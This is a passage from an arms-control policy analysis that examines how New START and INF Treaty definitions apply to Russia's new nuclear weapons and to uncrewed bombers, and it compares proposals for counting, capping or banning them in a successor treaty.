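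The wording does not quite support that conclusion. The phrase applies to a bomber's weapons and range, whereas "manned" is in the definition of an aircraft, which does not contain the phrase. Read literally, the treaty requires each machine to be manned before its type matters. The other side could reply that the treaty consistently treated bombers by type and that a B-21 without a cockpit is still a B-21. The text does not settle this, because New START defined a "new type" only for missiles. A missile was new if it differed from earlier ones in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 3 per cent in certain dimensions. Bombers had no such test, and the owner decided whether to declare a variant within a type.

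Existing heavy bombers modified to fly without a crew would probably still have been covered. Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* named the existing types of heavy bomber, including the B-52H, B-2A, Tu-95MS and Tu-160. To remove such a bomber from the count while keeping it in service, a country had to convert it for non-nuclear use under agreed procedures. If Russia had taken the cockpit out of a Tu-160 but kept its nuclear equipment, the United States could have argued that the bomber was already in the treaty database and had never been properly removed. That argument would not have worked for a newly designed uncrewed bomber with the same range and weapons.

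The definition of a heavy bomber let the two countries agree to exempt a bomber that met its tests, but it included no provision for adding one that failed them.

### Sarmat, Avangard and Russia's other new weapons

The treaty classified missiles by flight path, range and launch location. A ballistic missile followed a ballistic trajectory, like that of a thrown stone, for most of its flight. A land-based ballistic missile was an ICBM if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, and a ballistic missile that had been on a submarine was an SLBM if its range exceeded 600 kilometres. A cruise missile was an unmanned, self-propelled missile that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight.

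*Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (2019) applies the treaty to the six weapons Putin announced. Melamed and Rusten wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and took their technical information from a companion study by Jill Hruby.

Sarmat, the simplest case, met the definition of an ICBM, so each deployed missile would have counted under the 700 limit and its warheads under the 1,550 limit. A missile type still in testing was a "prototype" until its owner had launched more than 20 of the missiles or deployed a launcher for them. The treaty required notifications and identifiers for prototypes but did not count them under the central limits.

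Avangard is harder to classify because it glides for much of its flight instead of following a ballistic path, and New START had no rule for such vehicles. But Russia planned to put Avangard on the SS-19, an existing ICBM, and later on Sarmat, so Melamed and Rusten concluded that each glide vehicle would count as a warhead. That seems right, and Avangard also fits the treaty's definition of a reentry vehicle. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019, which suggests that it accepted this reading.

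However, a country that designed a new booster solely for glide vehicles could have argued that the weapon was not an ICBM because it did not follow a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight. The United States had accepted a similar distinction in START. That treaty banned aircraft from carrying ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, but an agreed statement excluded missiles if they or their payloads used aerodynamic lift to sustain any part of their flight.

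Russia carries Kinzhal on the MiG-31K, a fighter whose range is far below 8,000 kilometres, so Melamed and Rusten placed the combination outside New START. They also did not regard Kinzhal as a cruise missile. This matters because the treaty's cruise-missile test for a heavy bomber set no minimum range for the aircraft. If Kinzhal were a nuclear cruise missile with a range above 600 kilometres, every MiG-31K would have counted as a heavy bomber. Melamed and Rusten did not expect Kinzhal's range to exceed 600 kilometres, but Russia has claimed much more, so the MiG-31K's status depends more on Kinzhal's flight path than they suggested. Their classification is probably correct, because Kinzhal is closely related to a ground-launched ballistic missile.

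Zircon is a cruise missile, mainly for ships and submarines, with an estimated range of about 500 kilometres. Melamed and Rusten did not expect Russia to field it before the mid-2020s, but the date did not affect its legal status because New START did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles.

Burevestnik met New START's definition of a cruise missile, but it was not accountable under the treaty. The treaty used that definition only to decide which bombers were heavy and to inspect the weapons on them. Burevestnik is launched from the ground, and the only ground-launched missiles New START limited were ballistic. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which ended in 2019, banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Melamed and Rusten mention a theoretical range of 23,000 kilometres or more for Burevestnik, which would put it outside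 that ban as well.

New START measured the range of an air-launched cruise missile by how far it could fly before it ran out of fuel. Burevestnik's reactor could outlast the rest of the missile, so this method would not give a sensible figure for its range. A successor treaty needs another way to measure range, or a rule that any nuclear-powered weapon counts as having strategic range.

The Poseidon torpedo fit none of the treaty's categories. Although it is launched from a submarine, it is not an SLBM because it does not follow a ballistic trajectory, and it is not a cruise missile because it does not fly. Its launch tubes were not SLBM launchers, and neither the torpedoes nor the tubes would have counted under any of the three limits.

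The table gives Melamed and Rusten's results for the six Russian weapons. The results for bombers are inferences from the text.

| Weapon | Accountable under New START? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Yes | Land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km |
| Avangard on an ICBM | Yes, under the warhead limit | The ICBM that carries it is accountable |
| Kinzhal on a MiG-31K | No | The aircraft is not a heavy bomber |
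| Zircon | No | Short-range cruise missile, mainly for ships |
| Burevestnik | No | Cruise missile, but not carried by a bomber |
| Poseidon | No | Neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber |
| Nuclear-equipped B-21 with a cockpit | Yes, if it meets the range or missile test | Its design provides for a crew |
| B-21 without a cockpit | Disputed, probably no | "Manned" applies to each machine, though the type rule supports the opposite view |
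| New uncrewed bomber | Probably no | Not a "manned machine" |

None of these results depended on AI, because the tests concerned physical features and did not cover how a weapon navigated or who chose its target. A B-52 with machine-learned targeting software would still have been a heavy bomber. An ICBM with a new guidance program would not have counted as a new type, because the criteria for a new type did not include software.

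### What Article V allowed

New START distinguished new "types" from new "kinds" of weapons. Sarmat was a new type of ICBM, so the treaty's limits applied to it without further negotiation. A new kind was a long-range offensive weapon outside the existing definitions. Article V had one sentence on such weapons, which allowed a party that believed a new kind was emerging to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

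This right was weak. Either government could already put any subject on the commission's agenda, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says the sentence was included only for emphasis. The commission had no independent members and could not overrule either side. If the United States had raised Poseidon, Russia could have discussed it, refused to count it and kept building it.

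Even if the Russian delegation had agreed that Poseidon was a new kind of strategic offensive arm, the two sides would still have had to decide whether a torpedo in storage counted, whether it counted as one warhead, and whether the 800 limit should include the submarine's tubes. Article V did not settle these questions. According to Melamed and Rusten, both countries would have had to agree on whether and how the treaty applied to a new kind of arm.

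The United States and Russia disagreed from the beginning about what counted as a "new kind of strategic offensive arm," mainly because of American plans for long-range conventional weapons. During the negotiations, the United States said it would not consider a future non-nuclear system a new kind of strategic offensive arm unless it met one of the treaty's existing definitions. If Russia challenged that view, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter in the commission, but it could deploy the system in the meantime. Russia took a stricter view. Its 2011 law approving the treaty called for the commission to settle whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon before anyone deployed it.

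Russia's new nuclear weapons reversed these interests. The American statement did not exclude Poseidon or Burevestnik, since both are nuclear, and Melamed and Rusten considered them suitable subjects for the commission. Russian officials said in 2019 that Sarmat and Avangard could come under the treaty but that the nuclear-powered weapons did not fit its categories. By Russia's own earlier standard, the two governments should have settled that question in the commission before deployment. Each country wanted to read the treaty broadly for the other's weapons and narrowly for its own, and Article V let both keep their positions.

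New START was useful mainly as a forum for discussing weapons such as Poseidon. Melamed and Rusten argued for extending the treaty because both governments had already agreed to discuss such weapons there. They also expected Poseidon to arrive in 2027 or later, after even an extended treaty had ended. The discussions might have helped negotiators prepare a successor treaty, but they were unlikely to bring a deployed Poseidon under New START's limits.

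### When is a drone a cruise missile?

The long dispute over the INF Treaty shows that a definition can appear to cover a machine its drafters did not have in mind. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. It banned a ground-launched cruise missile if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle" with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. An armed American drone such as the Reaper has nobody aboard, propels itself, flies on wings, takes off from the ground and delivers weapons.

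The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has complained since 2001 that heavy combat drones fully met the definition. It repeated the complaint in 2014, after the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials rejected the complaint and gave several different reasons.

Thomas Moore, a former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff member, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that Russia had neither named a particular drone nor shown that the United States had tested or deployed one as a weapon-delivery vehicle. The first point was fair, but the second was weak because the United States had used armed drones in combat for more than a decade. A better argument would have been that such a drone releases a separate missile and is not itself the weapon, but the INF Treaty's wording did not clearly make that distinction.

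Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13* quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, as saying more bluntly that "a UAV is a UAV" (an unmanned aerial vehicle) and not a cruise missile. His distinction matches common usage but assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

The State Department drew a more useful distinction in a December 2017 fact sheet, which Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) covered. It said the INF Treaty did not restrict reusable armed drones that make two-way trips. A cruise missile destroys itself on arrival, while a Reaper normally returns to base. The distinction is sensible and probably reflects what the negotiators had in mind in 1987. But the treaty's definition did not contain the words "one-way" or "reusable", so Russia could keep citing the text.

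Russia had a tactical motive for complaining about the drones. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* lists them among several counter-accusations that Moscow made when it was accused of violations. However, if Russia first raised the matter in 2001, it did not invent the charge in 2014. A loose definition is dangerous in practice because a government can hold a reading for years as a minor grievance and bring it out when it needs an answer to a more serious charge. The two countries never settled what a drone was under the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew over the Russian missile, not the drones.

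START and New START used slightly different wording from the INF Treaty, defining a cruise missile as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled weapon-delivery vehicle". The added word "missile" presumably allowed American officials to say that the definition excluded remotely piloted airplanes. But New START did not define "missile", so the added word would not have settled whether drones were covered, which was also disputed under the INF Treaty.

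The American position in that dispute also creates a gap in how bombers are classified. If a reusable armed drone is not a cruise missile, and a machine without a crew is not an aircraft, an uncrewed bomber fits no category in New START. The United States had good reasons for both readings in their original contexts, but a new treaty that copied the old definitions would have the same gap.

### Replacement definitions

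The simplest repair is to remove "manned" from the definition of an aircraft. A drafter might write:

> "Aircraft" means any machine, with or without a crew, that can fly by deriving support from the air, except a missile. "Missile" means a vehicle designed to make a single journey and not to land for reuse.

The new definition would allow uncrewed bombers to meet the remaining definitions and would write the State Department's distinction into the treaty. The exception for missiles is necessary because a cruise missile with wings and an engine would otherwise count as an airplane. The new definition would also correct the smaller faults, since a missile tested from an uncrewed bomber would count as "air-launched" and a base for such bombers would count as an "air base".

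The treaty's range test would still miss some nuclear drones. New START measured a bomber's range with a load of 7,500 kilograms. A light drone might be able to cross an ocean with one small nuclear bomb but be unable to take off with 7,500 kilograms, so it would have no range for treaty purposes. Drafters could base an uncrewed aircraft's range on the lightest nuclear weapon it can carry, but the owner would not want to disclose that weight. A fixed load, such as 500 kilograms, would be easier to agree on, but it would also put some conventional reconnaissance and strike drones above the 8,000-kilometre mark. Those drones would not count if they had no nuclear equipment, but their owner would have to show that they had none.

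Under START, any bomber with an area of more than 310 square metres, as seen from directly overhead, was presumed to be a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfied the other side that it was not. The negotiators chose the figure to catch new bombers about the size of the Soviet Backfire. The same presumption might help with large uncrewed aircraft, provided that it did not first require proof that they were bombers. It would wrongly catch a big cargo drone until the owner showed that it was not a bomber, and it would miss a small, stealthy uncrewed bomber.

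A second approach starts from what makes an uncrewed platform different from a missile:

> "Uncrewed nuclear platform" means a vehicle that travels without a crew, has equipment to release a nuclear weapon, and can return to base or obey an order to turn back.

This definition covers nuclear-armed aerial and undersea drones. It misses Poseidon and Burevestnik because neither releases a separate weapon. Whether a vehicle can be recalled is also a poor test, because a software update or an added radio could change the answer without changing the vehicle's appearance. A country could avoid the definition by designing its drone for one-way missions, which would remove the one feature that might let the country stop an attack.

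One-way weapons need a definition that does not depend on wings or ballistic flight:

> "Long-range uncrewed nuclear weapon" means a self-propelled vehicle, other than a ballistic missile, that travels through air or water without a crew and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A nuclear-powered vehicle is presumed to have that range. The definition covers a vehicle only if its owner has tested or deployed at least one vehicle of the same type to deliver a nuclear weapon.

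The definition would cover both Poseidon and Burevestnik, and the presumption avoids an argument about when a reactor runs out of fuel. But it would also cover a nuclear-armed uncrewed bomber, which would then count twice unless the text excluded aircraft. A very long-range cruise missile on an ordinary bomber would raise the same problem. Because of the words "any one of which", a single nuclear test version of a large undersea drone would bring every conventional drone of that type under the definition.

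The 5,500-kilometre threshold is also too high for weapons launched at sea. A submarine off an enemy coast could release a battery-powered nuclear torpedo with a range of 1,000 kilometres, and the definition would not cover it. New START set the threshold for submarine-launched ballistic missiles at 600 kilometres, which excluded tactical naval weapons. Using 600 kilometres here would cover the torpedo, but also nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, which New START did not count. The two governments should decide explicitly whether to include those missiles.

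Finally, the treaty could name Poseidon and Burevestnik, as Article III named the existing missiles and bombers. This would remove any doubt that the treaty covered those two weapons, without unintentionally covering others. But it would not cover later designs, and a country could dispute whether a modified torpedo with a new name was still Poseidon.

| Definition | Covers | Wrongly includes | Misses |
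|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft without the word "manned" | Uncrewed heavy bombers | Few systems, unless a lower test load or an area rule adds conventional drones | Light nuclear drones under the old range test; Poseidon; Burevestnik |
| Uncrewed nuclear platform | Nuclear drones that can return or turn back | Short-range nuclear drones, if the treaty is meant to be strategic | One-way weapons |
| Long-range uncrewed nuclear weapon | Poseidon and Burevestnik | Uncrewed bombers and some bomber-carried missiles, which may count twice; conventional drones of a type once tested with a nuclear weapon | Shorter-range torpedoes launched near a coast |
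| Named weapons | Poseidon and Burevestnik | Nothing | Later designs |

The best combination is probably the new definition of aircraft and the definition of long-range uncrewed nuclear weapons, with the second excluding aircraft and anything they carry. The treaty should also name Poseidon and Burevestnik as existing examples, so that neither government can accept the definition and then claim that its own weapon falls outside it. The separate category for uncrewed platforms adds little and would make accountability depend on the recall function, which is the hardest feature to see.

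## Choosing what to count, cap or ban

After defining which weapons an agreement covers, the two governments must decide how to restrict them. They could count Poseidon and Burevestnik under New START's old ceilings, set a separate, lower ceiling for them, ban their deployment or ban their testing. Melamed and Rusten posed a version of this choice in 2019, asking whether future agreements should limit every new kind of strategic-range nuclear weapon or ban those that are especially destabilising or prone to accidents.

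The best choice may differ by weapon. A cap suits a torpedo carried by a few large submarines better than it suits a missile whose main danger so far has come from testing. No state is known to have fielded nuclear-armed aerial drones, so states would give up very little by banning them.

### Four obligations compared

The table shows how each obligation would apply to Poseidon and Burevestnik.

| Obligation | What it restrains | What Russia gives up | What the United States gives up | What it leaves out |
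|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count under the old ceilings | The size of the whole force | One missile warhead for each new weapon, if it is at the warhead ceiling | Room under the ceilings for any similar weapon it builds | Testing, explosive power, the mix of weapons |
| Separate lower ceiling | The number of new weapons | Growth beyond the ceiling | The option to build more than the ceiling | Testing, and every weapon below the ceiling |
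| Ban on deployment | Weapons ready for use | Both weapons as part of its forces | The option to deploy its own | Testing, production and storage, unless the text adds them |
| Ban on testing | Development and reliability | Further trials | The option to test its own | Weapons that already work well enough to deploy |

The American column is mostly hypothetical because the United States has nothing comparable. An agreement on these two weapons alone would require Russia to give up weapons it has built in exchange for an American promise not to build any, which explains much of the bargaining problem.

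If Russia had two submarines with six Poseidons each and nine Burevestnik launchers with one missile each, with no reloads and one warhead per weapon, counting them would add 12 + 9 = 21 delivery vehicles and 21 warheads. That is 3 per cent of the 700 limit and about 1.4 per cent of the 1,550 limit. The tubes and launchers would take up 2.6 per cent of the 800 limit.

Only the warhead limit would be likely to constrain Russia. Russia has kept well under 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but the State Department thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over, according to Gottemoeller's *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"* (2025). If Russia had exactly 1,550 warheads, it would have to make room for the new weapons, perhaps by taking one warhead off each of 21 missiles that carry several. That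 reduction would be small, and Russia could reverse it by storing the warheads and loading them again later.

Counting therefore means that a country at the limit must give up one missile warhead for each new weapon it deploys. Explosive power doesn't affect the count, so a torpedo of several megatons would count the same as an ordinary reentry vehicle. This gives a country some reason to make each new weapon very powerful, though New START had the same flaw for missiles. Counting also doesn't limit substitution, so Russia could deploy 300 torpedoes if it removed 300 warheads from its missiles.

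If the treaty leaves the new weapons out, a country can build them without using up any of its treaty allowance. Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, reports that by 2018 Russia had stopped work on a rail-mobile missile and on the RS-26, a smaller ballistic missile, both of which the existing treaty covered. This freed resources for weapons that no agreement covered. The treaty's gaps did nothing to discourage this shift, but they were probably not its main cause, since Starchak traces the new weapons to Russian fears of American missile defences and precise conventional missiles.

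A separate ceiling would stop unlimited substitution, but its effect depends on whether the new weapons count towards the central limits or are allowed in addition to them. Suppose the ceiling is 21. If the new weapons count towards the central limits, Russia can have no more than 21 of them and still has to give up 21 missile warheads to deploy them all. If they are additional, Russia may have 1,571 warheads in all, so the agreement would authorise an increase. START set a precedent for the first approach by allowing the Soviet Union 154 heavy ICBMs within its larger totals.

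The exact ceiling would affect Russia's plans more than its present force. In 2019 an unnamed source told TASS that the navy would put more than 30 Poseidons on combat duty. A ceiling of 12 torpedoes would rule out more than half of that plan without affecting the two existing submarines. The ceiling would also tend to become an entitlement. If it applied equally to both countries, the United States would gain the right to 12 nuclear-powered torpedoes it does not have, and Starchak notes that Americans have begun to discuss whether they need such weapons.

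A ban on deployment goes further, but it could be weak depending on how it defines "deployed". New START counted a missile as deployed only if it was on a launcher. Under a similar definition, Russia could keep finished Poseidons in a warehouse on Kamchatka, near submarines with empty tubes. To prevent this, the ban would also have to cover production and storage. Russia would then have to find another use for the submarine *Khabarovsk*, whose design leaves no room for ballistic missiles.

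A ban on testing would act earlier and would be more useful against Burevestnik than against most weapons, because so few of its known tests have succeeded. A military that cannot test a missile with that record has little reason to rely on it. The ban would also immediately remove the danger of crashes. However, Russia could still deploy the missile after little testing, and the October 2025 flight, if it went as Russian officials described, has already made a test ban less useful. Negotiating a ban could also prompt a burst of tests before it took effect. A test ban makes no sense for uncrewed bombers, because uncrewed flight has many conventional uses.

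### Vaddi and Acton's follow-on treaty

The most detailed proposal is *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. It proposed that the United States and Russia extend New START, which was still in force, and then negotiate a successor based on the treaty's text. The successor would count nuclear-powered torpedoes and intercontinental ground-launched glide missiles under all three central limits, and would ban nuclear-powered cruise missiles.

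They argue for counting the torpedoes and glide missiles because a government could otherwise add as many of either as it liked while still complying with the treaty. Poseidon also seemed easy to count because Russia planned to carry it on a dedicated submarine, much as it carries SLBMs, and negotiators could assume one warhead per torpedo.

Vaddi and Acton also proposed counting reloads. Reports at the time disagreed on whether *Khabarovsk* would carry six torpedoes or eight, and they suggested that it might have six tubes and two spares. Under their rules it would then count as six launchers, eight torpedoes and eight deployed warheads. New START counted no warheads for spare missiles, but the stricter rule seems right for a submarine that could be reloaded at sea. Counting the spares on two such boats would raise the total in the example above from 21 to 25.

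Including glide missiles makes the proposal a trade. Glide missiles and Poseidon would both count whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, as a conventionally armed ICBM would have under New START. The United States has flight-tested glide weapons of intercontinental range, and Russia fears that a conventional version could destroy its nuclear forces. Under the proposal, every such American missile would use up part of an allowance meant mainly for nuclear weapons. Russia would get some protection against these missiles in exchange for counting Poseidon. The rule would also cover a future Russian glide missile on a booster that did not qualify as an ICBM.

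Vaddi and Acton did not suggest numerical limits, saying that military planners and negotiators would set them anyway. They wanted a lower ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles than New START's 1,550 to 700, or about 2.2 to 1. Many Russian silos hold missiles with four, six or ten warheads, and an attacker could expect to destroy each missile with two warheads. That gives the United States a reason to strike first in a crisis and Russia a reason to launch before the United States does.

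A lower limit would leave Russia with fewer warheads to deploy, so it would give up more by using part of the limit on a torpedo. In 2013 the Obama administration concluded that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic weapons by up to a third. With a limit of about 1,030 warheads, the 21 weapons in the example would take up 2 per cent of the total instead of 1.4. That is still a small share, but Russia would have to make room for them while already taking warheads off its largest missiles.

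Vaddi and Acton proposed a ban on researching, producing, flight-testing and deploying nuclear-powered cruise missiles. They thought the missiles offered Russia only a modest military benefit because it was already developing other long-range weapons that could evade missile defences. The drawbacks they weighed against this benefit were expense, technical difficulty and, above all, the environmental risk of testing, for which they cited the fatal 2019 accident. A ban would also help Russia reassure its European neighbours, who would be exposed to any further accidents.

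Most of this reasoning has held up. Burevestnik still adds little to what Russia's other missiles can do. But in 2020 the programme seemed to be in serious trouble, so Russia would have been giving up a missile that barely worked. Russia has since reported a 14,000-kilometre flight and built much of a probable launch base. It would now be giving up an apparent success, so it would presumably ask for more in return.

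It is less clear why Poseidon should be treated more gently. Its reactor could also end up on the seabed after a failed test, and its military value is doubtful too. The best reasons for the difference are probably practical. An air-breathing reactor that crashes or leaks can spread radioactive material over a wide area, whereas the torpedo's reactor operates underwater. The submarines that carry Poseidon are also much easier to find and count than mobile missile launchers, and Russia might accept a limit on Poseidon even if it refused a ban. These are reasons to start with counting, but they do not show that a ban would be wrong.

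The proposal also includes a stronger version of Article V. A new kind of strategic offensive arm would count automatically, and the two sides would negotiate only procedures such as exhibitions and inspections. Each government would declare every year any weapons it was developing that might qualify. An agreed list of new kinds would include nuclear-armed, ground-launched cruise missiles of intercontinental range, so a Burevestnik with a non-nuclear engine would count, while the nuclear-powered version would remain illegal.

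The clause would not, however, apply to weapons deployed before the treaty took effect. This does not matter for Poseidon, which the treaty would count by definition. But if negotiators dropped the ban on Burevestnik to get an agreement, and Russia deployed the missile before ratification, the clause would not cover it. Negotiators who give up the ban should therefore write the missile into the central limits at the same time.

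### Quincy's proposal and the Dark Eagle problem

Shortly before New START expired, the Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* proposed a successor that would keep the old caps and add limits on Burevestnik, Poseidon and Dark Eagle, a US Army glide missile with a conventional warhead. The institute is an American think tank that favours military restraint. The proposal doesn't give numbers for these limits or specify whether the three weapons would count under the old caps or new ones.

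Including Dark Eagle gives Russia something in return. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, said in 2020 that if the Americans wanted to include Poseidon, he would raise the question of their orbital drone. Dark Eagle is a more sensible thing to trade than that spaceplane. An American official put its range at 3,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from London.

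Dark Eagle fits badly under New START's ceilings. Vaddi and Acton deliberately exempted ground-launched glide missiles with a range below 5,500 kilometres, because the treaty was about weapons that could reach the other country from their normal bases. Dark Eagle cannot reach Russia from most of the United States. If it counted one for one, the United States could deploy one fewer nuclear warhead for every conventional missile the Army fielded, even those on Guam meant for a war with China.

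A separate ceiling would avoid this, and so would a promise to keep Dark Eagle out of Europe. The promise seems closer to what Russia would want, since it is concerned about where the missile is based. Russia would have to accept similar limits on its own conventional missiles of comparable range, or the United States would be making two concessions. Such a deal would start to resemble the old INF Treaty, and Quincy's short list does not address how much larger the negotiation would become.

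Quincy also differs from Vaddi and Acton over Burevestnik. A limit would be easier to negotiate than a ban, and it makes sense if the aim is only to prevent a large deployment. But even a limit of nine missiles would do little to prevent another accident, because Russia could keep some of the missiles and go on testing them.

### Banning nuclear weapons on drones

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, suggested a ban on a different set of weapons in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* (2025). She proposed that Russia and the United States consider banning nuclear weapons on short- to intermediate-range missiles and drones. The two countries could then look for ways to propose the ban to other nuclear states. She pointed to the rapid spread of missiles and drones, and argued that no country should want to face a nuclear weapon hidden in a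 drone swarm.

The ban would apply to the combination of a vehicle and a nuclear warhead, not to the vehicle alone. Armed forces could therefore keep all their conventional drones and missiles, which is essential now that so many militaries depend on drones. A defender that saw a hundred drones approaching could also be more confident that they were all conventional, if it trusted the ban. Whether anyone could check what a drone carries is a separate problem.

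The ban would not cover large uncrewed bombers, or Poseidon and Burevestnik, whose ranges are much too long. Gottemoeller gives no distances, but if "intermediate" ends at 5,500 kilometres, as it did in the INF Treaty, there would be a gap between her ban and New START's range test for heavy bombers, which covered aircraft with ranges above 8,000 kilometres. A nuclear drone with a range of 6,500 kilometres and only gravity bombs on board would be legal and uncounted. Drafters could close the gap by counting uncrewed nuclear aircraft with ranges above the ban's upper limit.

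The ban would require much less of states on drones than on missiles, because no state would have to withdraw any drones. The missile ban would affect Russia's large force of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which includes the nuclear-capable Kinzhal. Starchak writes that Putin does not intend to give up such weapons, because they compensate for NATO's conventional strength. Read literally, the ban would also prohibit the nuclear cruise missiles that US B-52 bombers rely on, which have ranges far below 5,500 kilometres. An exemption for missiles on accountable bombers would solve that problem, though Russia would want the same exemption.

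At a NATO meeting in 2010, a senior Norwegian defence official proposed a global effort to cap and then eliminate all nuclear-armed cruise missiles, according to the Toda Peace Institute (2018). Norway was worried about Russian weapons that others called "tactical" but that could reach Oslo. In 2015 Andrew Weber, who had co-chaired the meeting, and William Perry, a former US defence secretary, publicly asked the Obama administration to cancel its planned air-launched nuclear cruise missile and lead the effort to eliminate nuclear-armed cruise missiles of any range, according to APLN's *Nuclear Armed Cruise Missiles Should be Banned* (2020).

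That version would cover Burevestnik and require both countries to give up something of value. This is its main advantage over a ban on nuclear-powered missiles, but it is also why that version failed, since the United States went ahead with the new missile. Gottemoeller's ban on drones could succeed where the broader ban did not if the two governments agreed on it first and left shorter-range missiles for later. She also hoped it might give China a way into talks. President Xi Jinping's statement at the November 2026 summit is slightly encouraging because it left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association noted.

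### Would a ban reward Russia for building the weapons?

A government that gets concessions for scrapping a weapon has a reason to build another. This worry is well founded for Russia. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that limits on the new weapons could be discussed only together with the reasons for building them, including American missile defence and long-range conventional strike. Starchak expects Moscow to demand concessions on both and sees no sign that Washington would make them.

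Some Russian experts see the problem as one of bargaining power. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, thinks it will be extremely difficult to bring the weapons into a treaty unless the United States develops something comparable. NATO set a precedent in the 1980s by deploying new missiles in Europe, which the INF Treaty then eliminated together with their Soviet counterparts. But an American equivalent of Poseidon would take years to build and have little purpose other than to be traded away, and it would confirm to other states that building unusual weapons is a good way to start negotiations.

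The seriousness of the objection depends on what the United States gives up. If it gave up missile defences that might stop dozens of warheads in return for 12 torpedoes, Russia would have gained a great deal by building them. If both countries counted their own new weapons under equal ceilings, Russia would receive no special concession for Poseidon and would have to decide whether a torpedo was worth more to it than a missile warhead. Counting Poseidon against American glide missiles falls somewhere in between, though the United States would only be accepting a limit on a similar capability that it has not deployed.

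Rules that apply before a weapon exists avoid most of the problem of governments developing weapons to trade them away. A government can't win a concession for giving up a nuclear-armed drone it never built. A clause that automatically counted new kinds of weapon would also make it pointless to develop one as a bargaining chip, because it would count against its owner's allowance from the first day. The exception for weapons already deployed would weaken this effect by rewarding a government that rushed to deploy before the clause applied.

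Russia may also not regard the weapons mainly as bargaining chips. Starchak suggests that Russia may come to see them as central to its security, as it does its shorter-range nuclear weapons. In that case a ban would be less of a reward and much harder to get. Russia also has little financial incentive to accept limits, because limiting a handful of weapons saves very little money.

### Do 21 weapons matter?

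In an article about a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that Russia's existing nuclear forces already threaten the United States and that the new weapons "wouldn't appreciably change the nuclear deterrence equation". The 28 specialists in the study struggled to find a good reason for Russia to spend so much on them. In terms of numbers, the magazine is plainly right, because Russia could load about thirty times as many extra warheads on its existing missiles as the 21 in the example. In her Senate testimony, Gottemoeller said little about the novel weapons and much about that potential increase, which a return to the old caps would prevent.

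There are still reasons for an agreement to cover these weapons, even in small numbers. The case for banning Burevestnik rests on the risk of an accident, which a single missile can cause. The case for counting Poseidon is that the force is small today but could grow if nothing limits it, and a treaty is much easier to write before *Khabarovsk* has several sister ships. Russian officials also seem to think small numbers are useful. Starchak describes an argument in Moscow that a very small number of these systems is enough to create new threats for the West.

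If the objection is right that 21 weapons hardly change the balance, then Russia loses hardly anything by counting them. But the small number is a good reason not to concede much for a ban, and an even better reason not to delay a return to the 1,550 limit until Russia agrees to one.

### Counting uncrewed bombers

The rule for counting bombers could make a far larger difference than Poseidon. Suppose a country had 20 uncrewed bombers, each able to carry eight nuclear weapons, and a corrected definition made them heavy bombers. No country has such a force. The bombers would count as 20 delivery vehicles under any of the rules below, but the number of warheads counted would vary widely.

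| Counting rule | Warheads counted | Share of 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| One per bomber, as in New START | 20 | 1.3% |
| Weapons on board, all bombers fully loaded | 160 | 10.3% |
| Weapons on board, all bombers parked empty | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed at full capacity | 160 | 10.3% |

Under the old rule, 140 weapons would go uncounted, nearly seven times the Russian force in the first example. The rule gives a country a reason to move warheads from missiles to bombers and to put as many as possible on each aircraft. It also favours large aircraft over small ones, since 160 drones with one weapon each would count as 160 vehicles and 160 warheads. A few large bombers are easier to see and count than many small drones, but if a bomber lost its radio link, eight weapons would be at risk instead of one.

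The lenient rule assumed that bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons and were too slow for a surprise attack. Neither assumption is reliable for an uncrewed bomber that can wait near its target with nuclear weapons on board.

Counting the weapons on board would give a country a strong reason to leave the aircraft empty. This would improve safety by discouraging armed patrols, which would use up part of the country's warhead allowance. In a crisis, however, ground crews could load all 20 bombers within days, and a country that had filled the rest of its allowance with missile warheads would then exceed the limit by 160.

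A fixed count of eight would avoid that jump, because loading the bombers would not change the total. Their owner would have a reason to build aircraft that carry fewer weapons, or to understate what they can carry, so the agreement would need a way to establish capacity. If crewed bombers still counted as one, an uncrewed bomber carrying the same load would use up eight times as much of the warhead limit. That may be desirable, because it would discourage uncrewed nuclear bombers without banning them, and the US Air Force would lose nothing as long as it kept people aboard for nuclear missions.

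The B-21 would be hard to classify under this arrangement because the same aircraft might fly with or without a crew. Its owner would naturally declare it crewed, count it as a single warhead, and could then remove the crew later. Vaddi and Acton addressed a similar problem with B-21s that the Air Force might reserve for conventional missions. They proposed that each country designate new bombers as nuclear or non-nuclear before first deploying them and keep the two groups at separate bases. A country could later move a bomber into the nuclear group but not out of it. To prevent countries from undercounting bombers that can fly without a crew, negotiators could add a third group for nuclear bombers with that ability and count those at full capacity.

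## Choosing a legal form and getting the parties to agree

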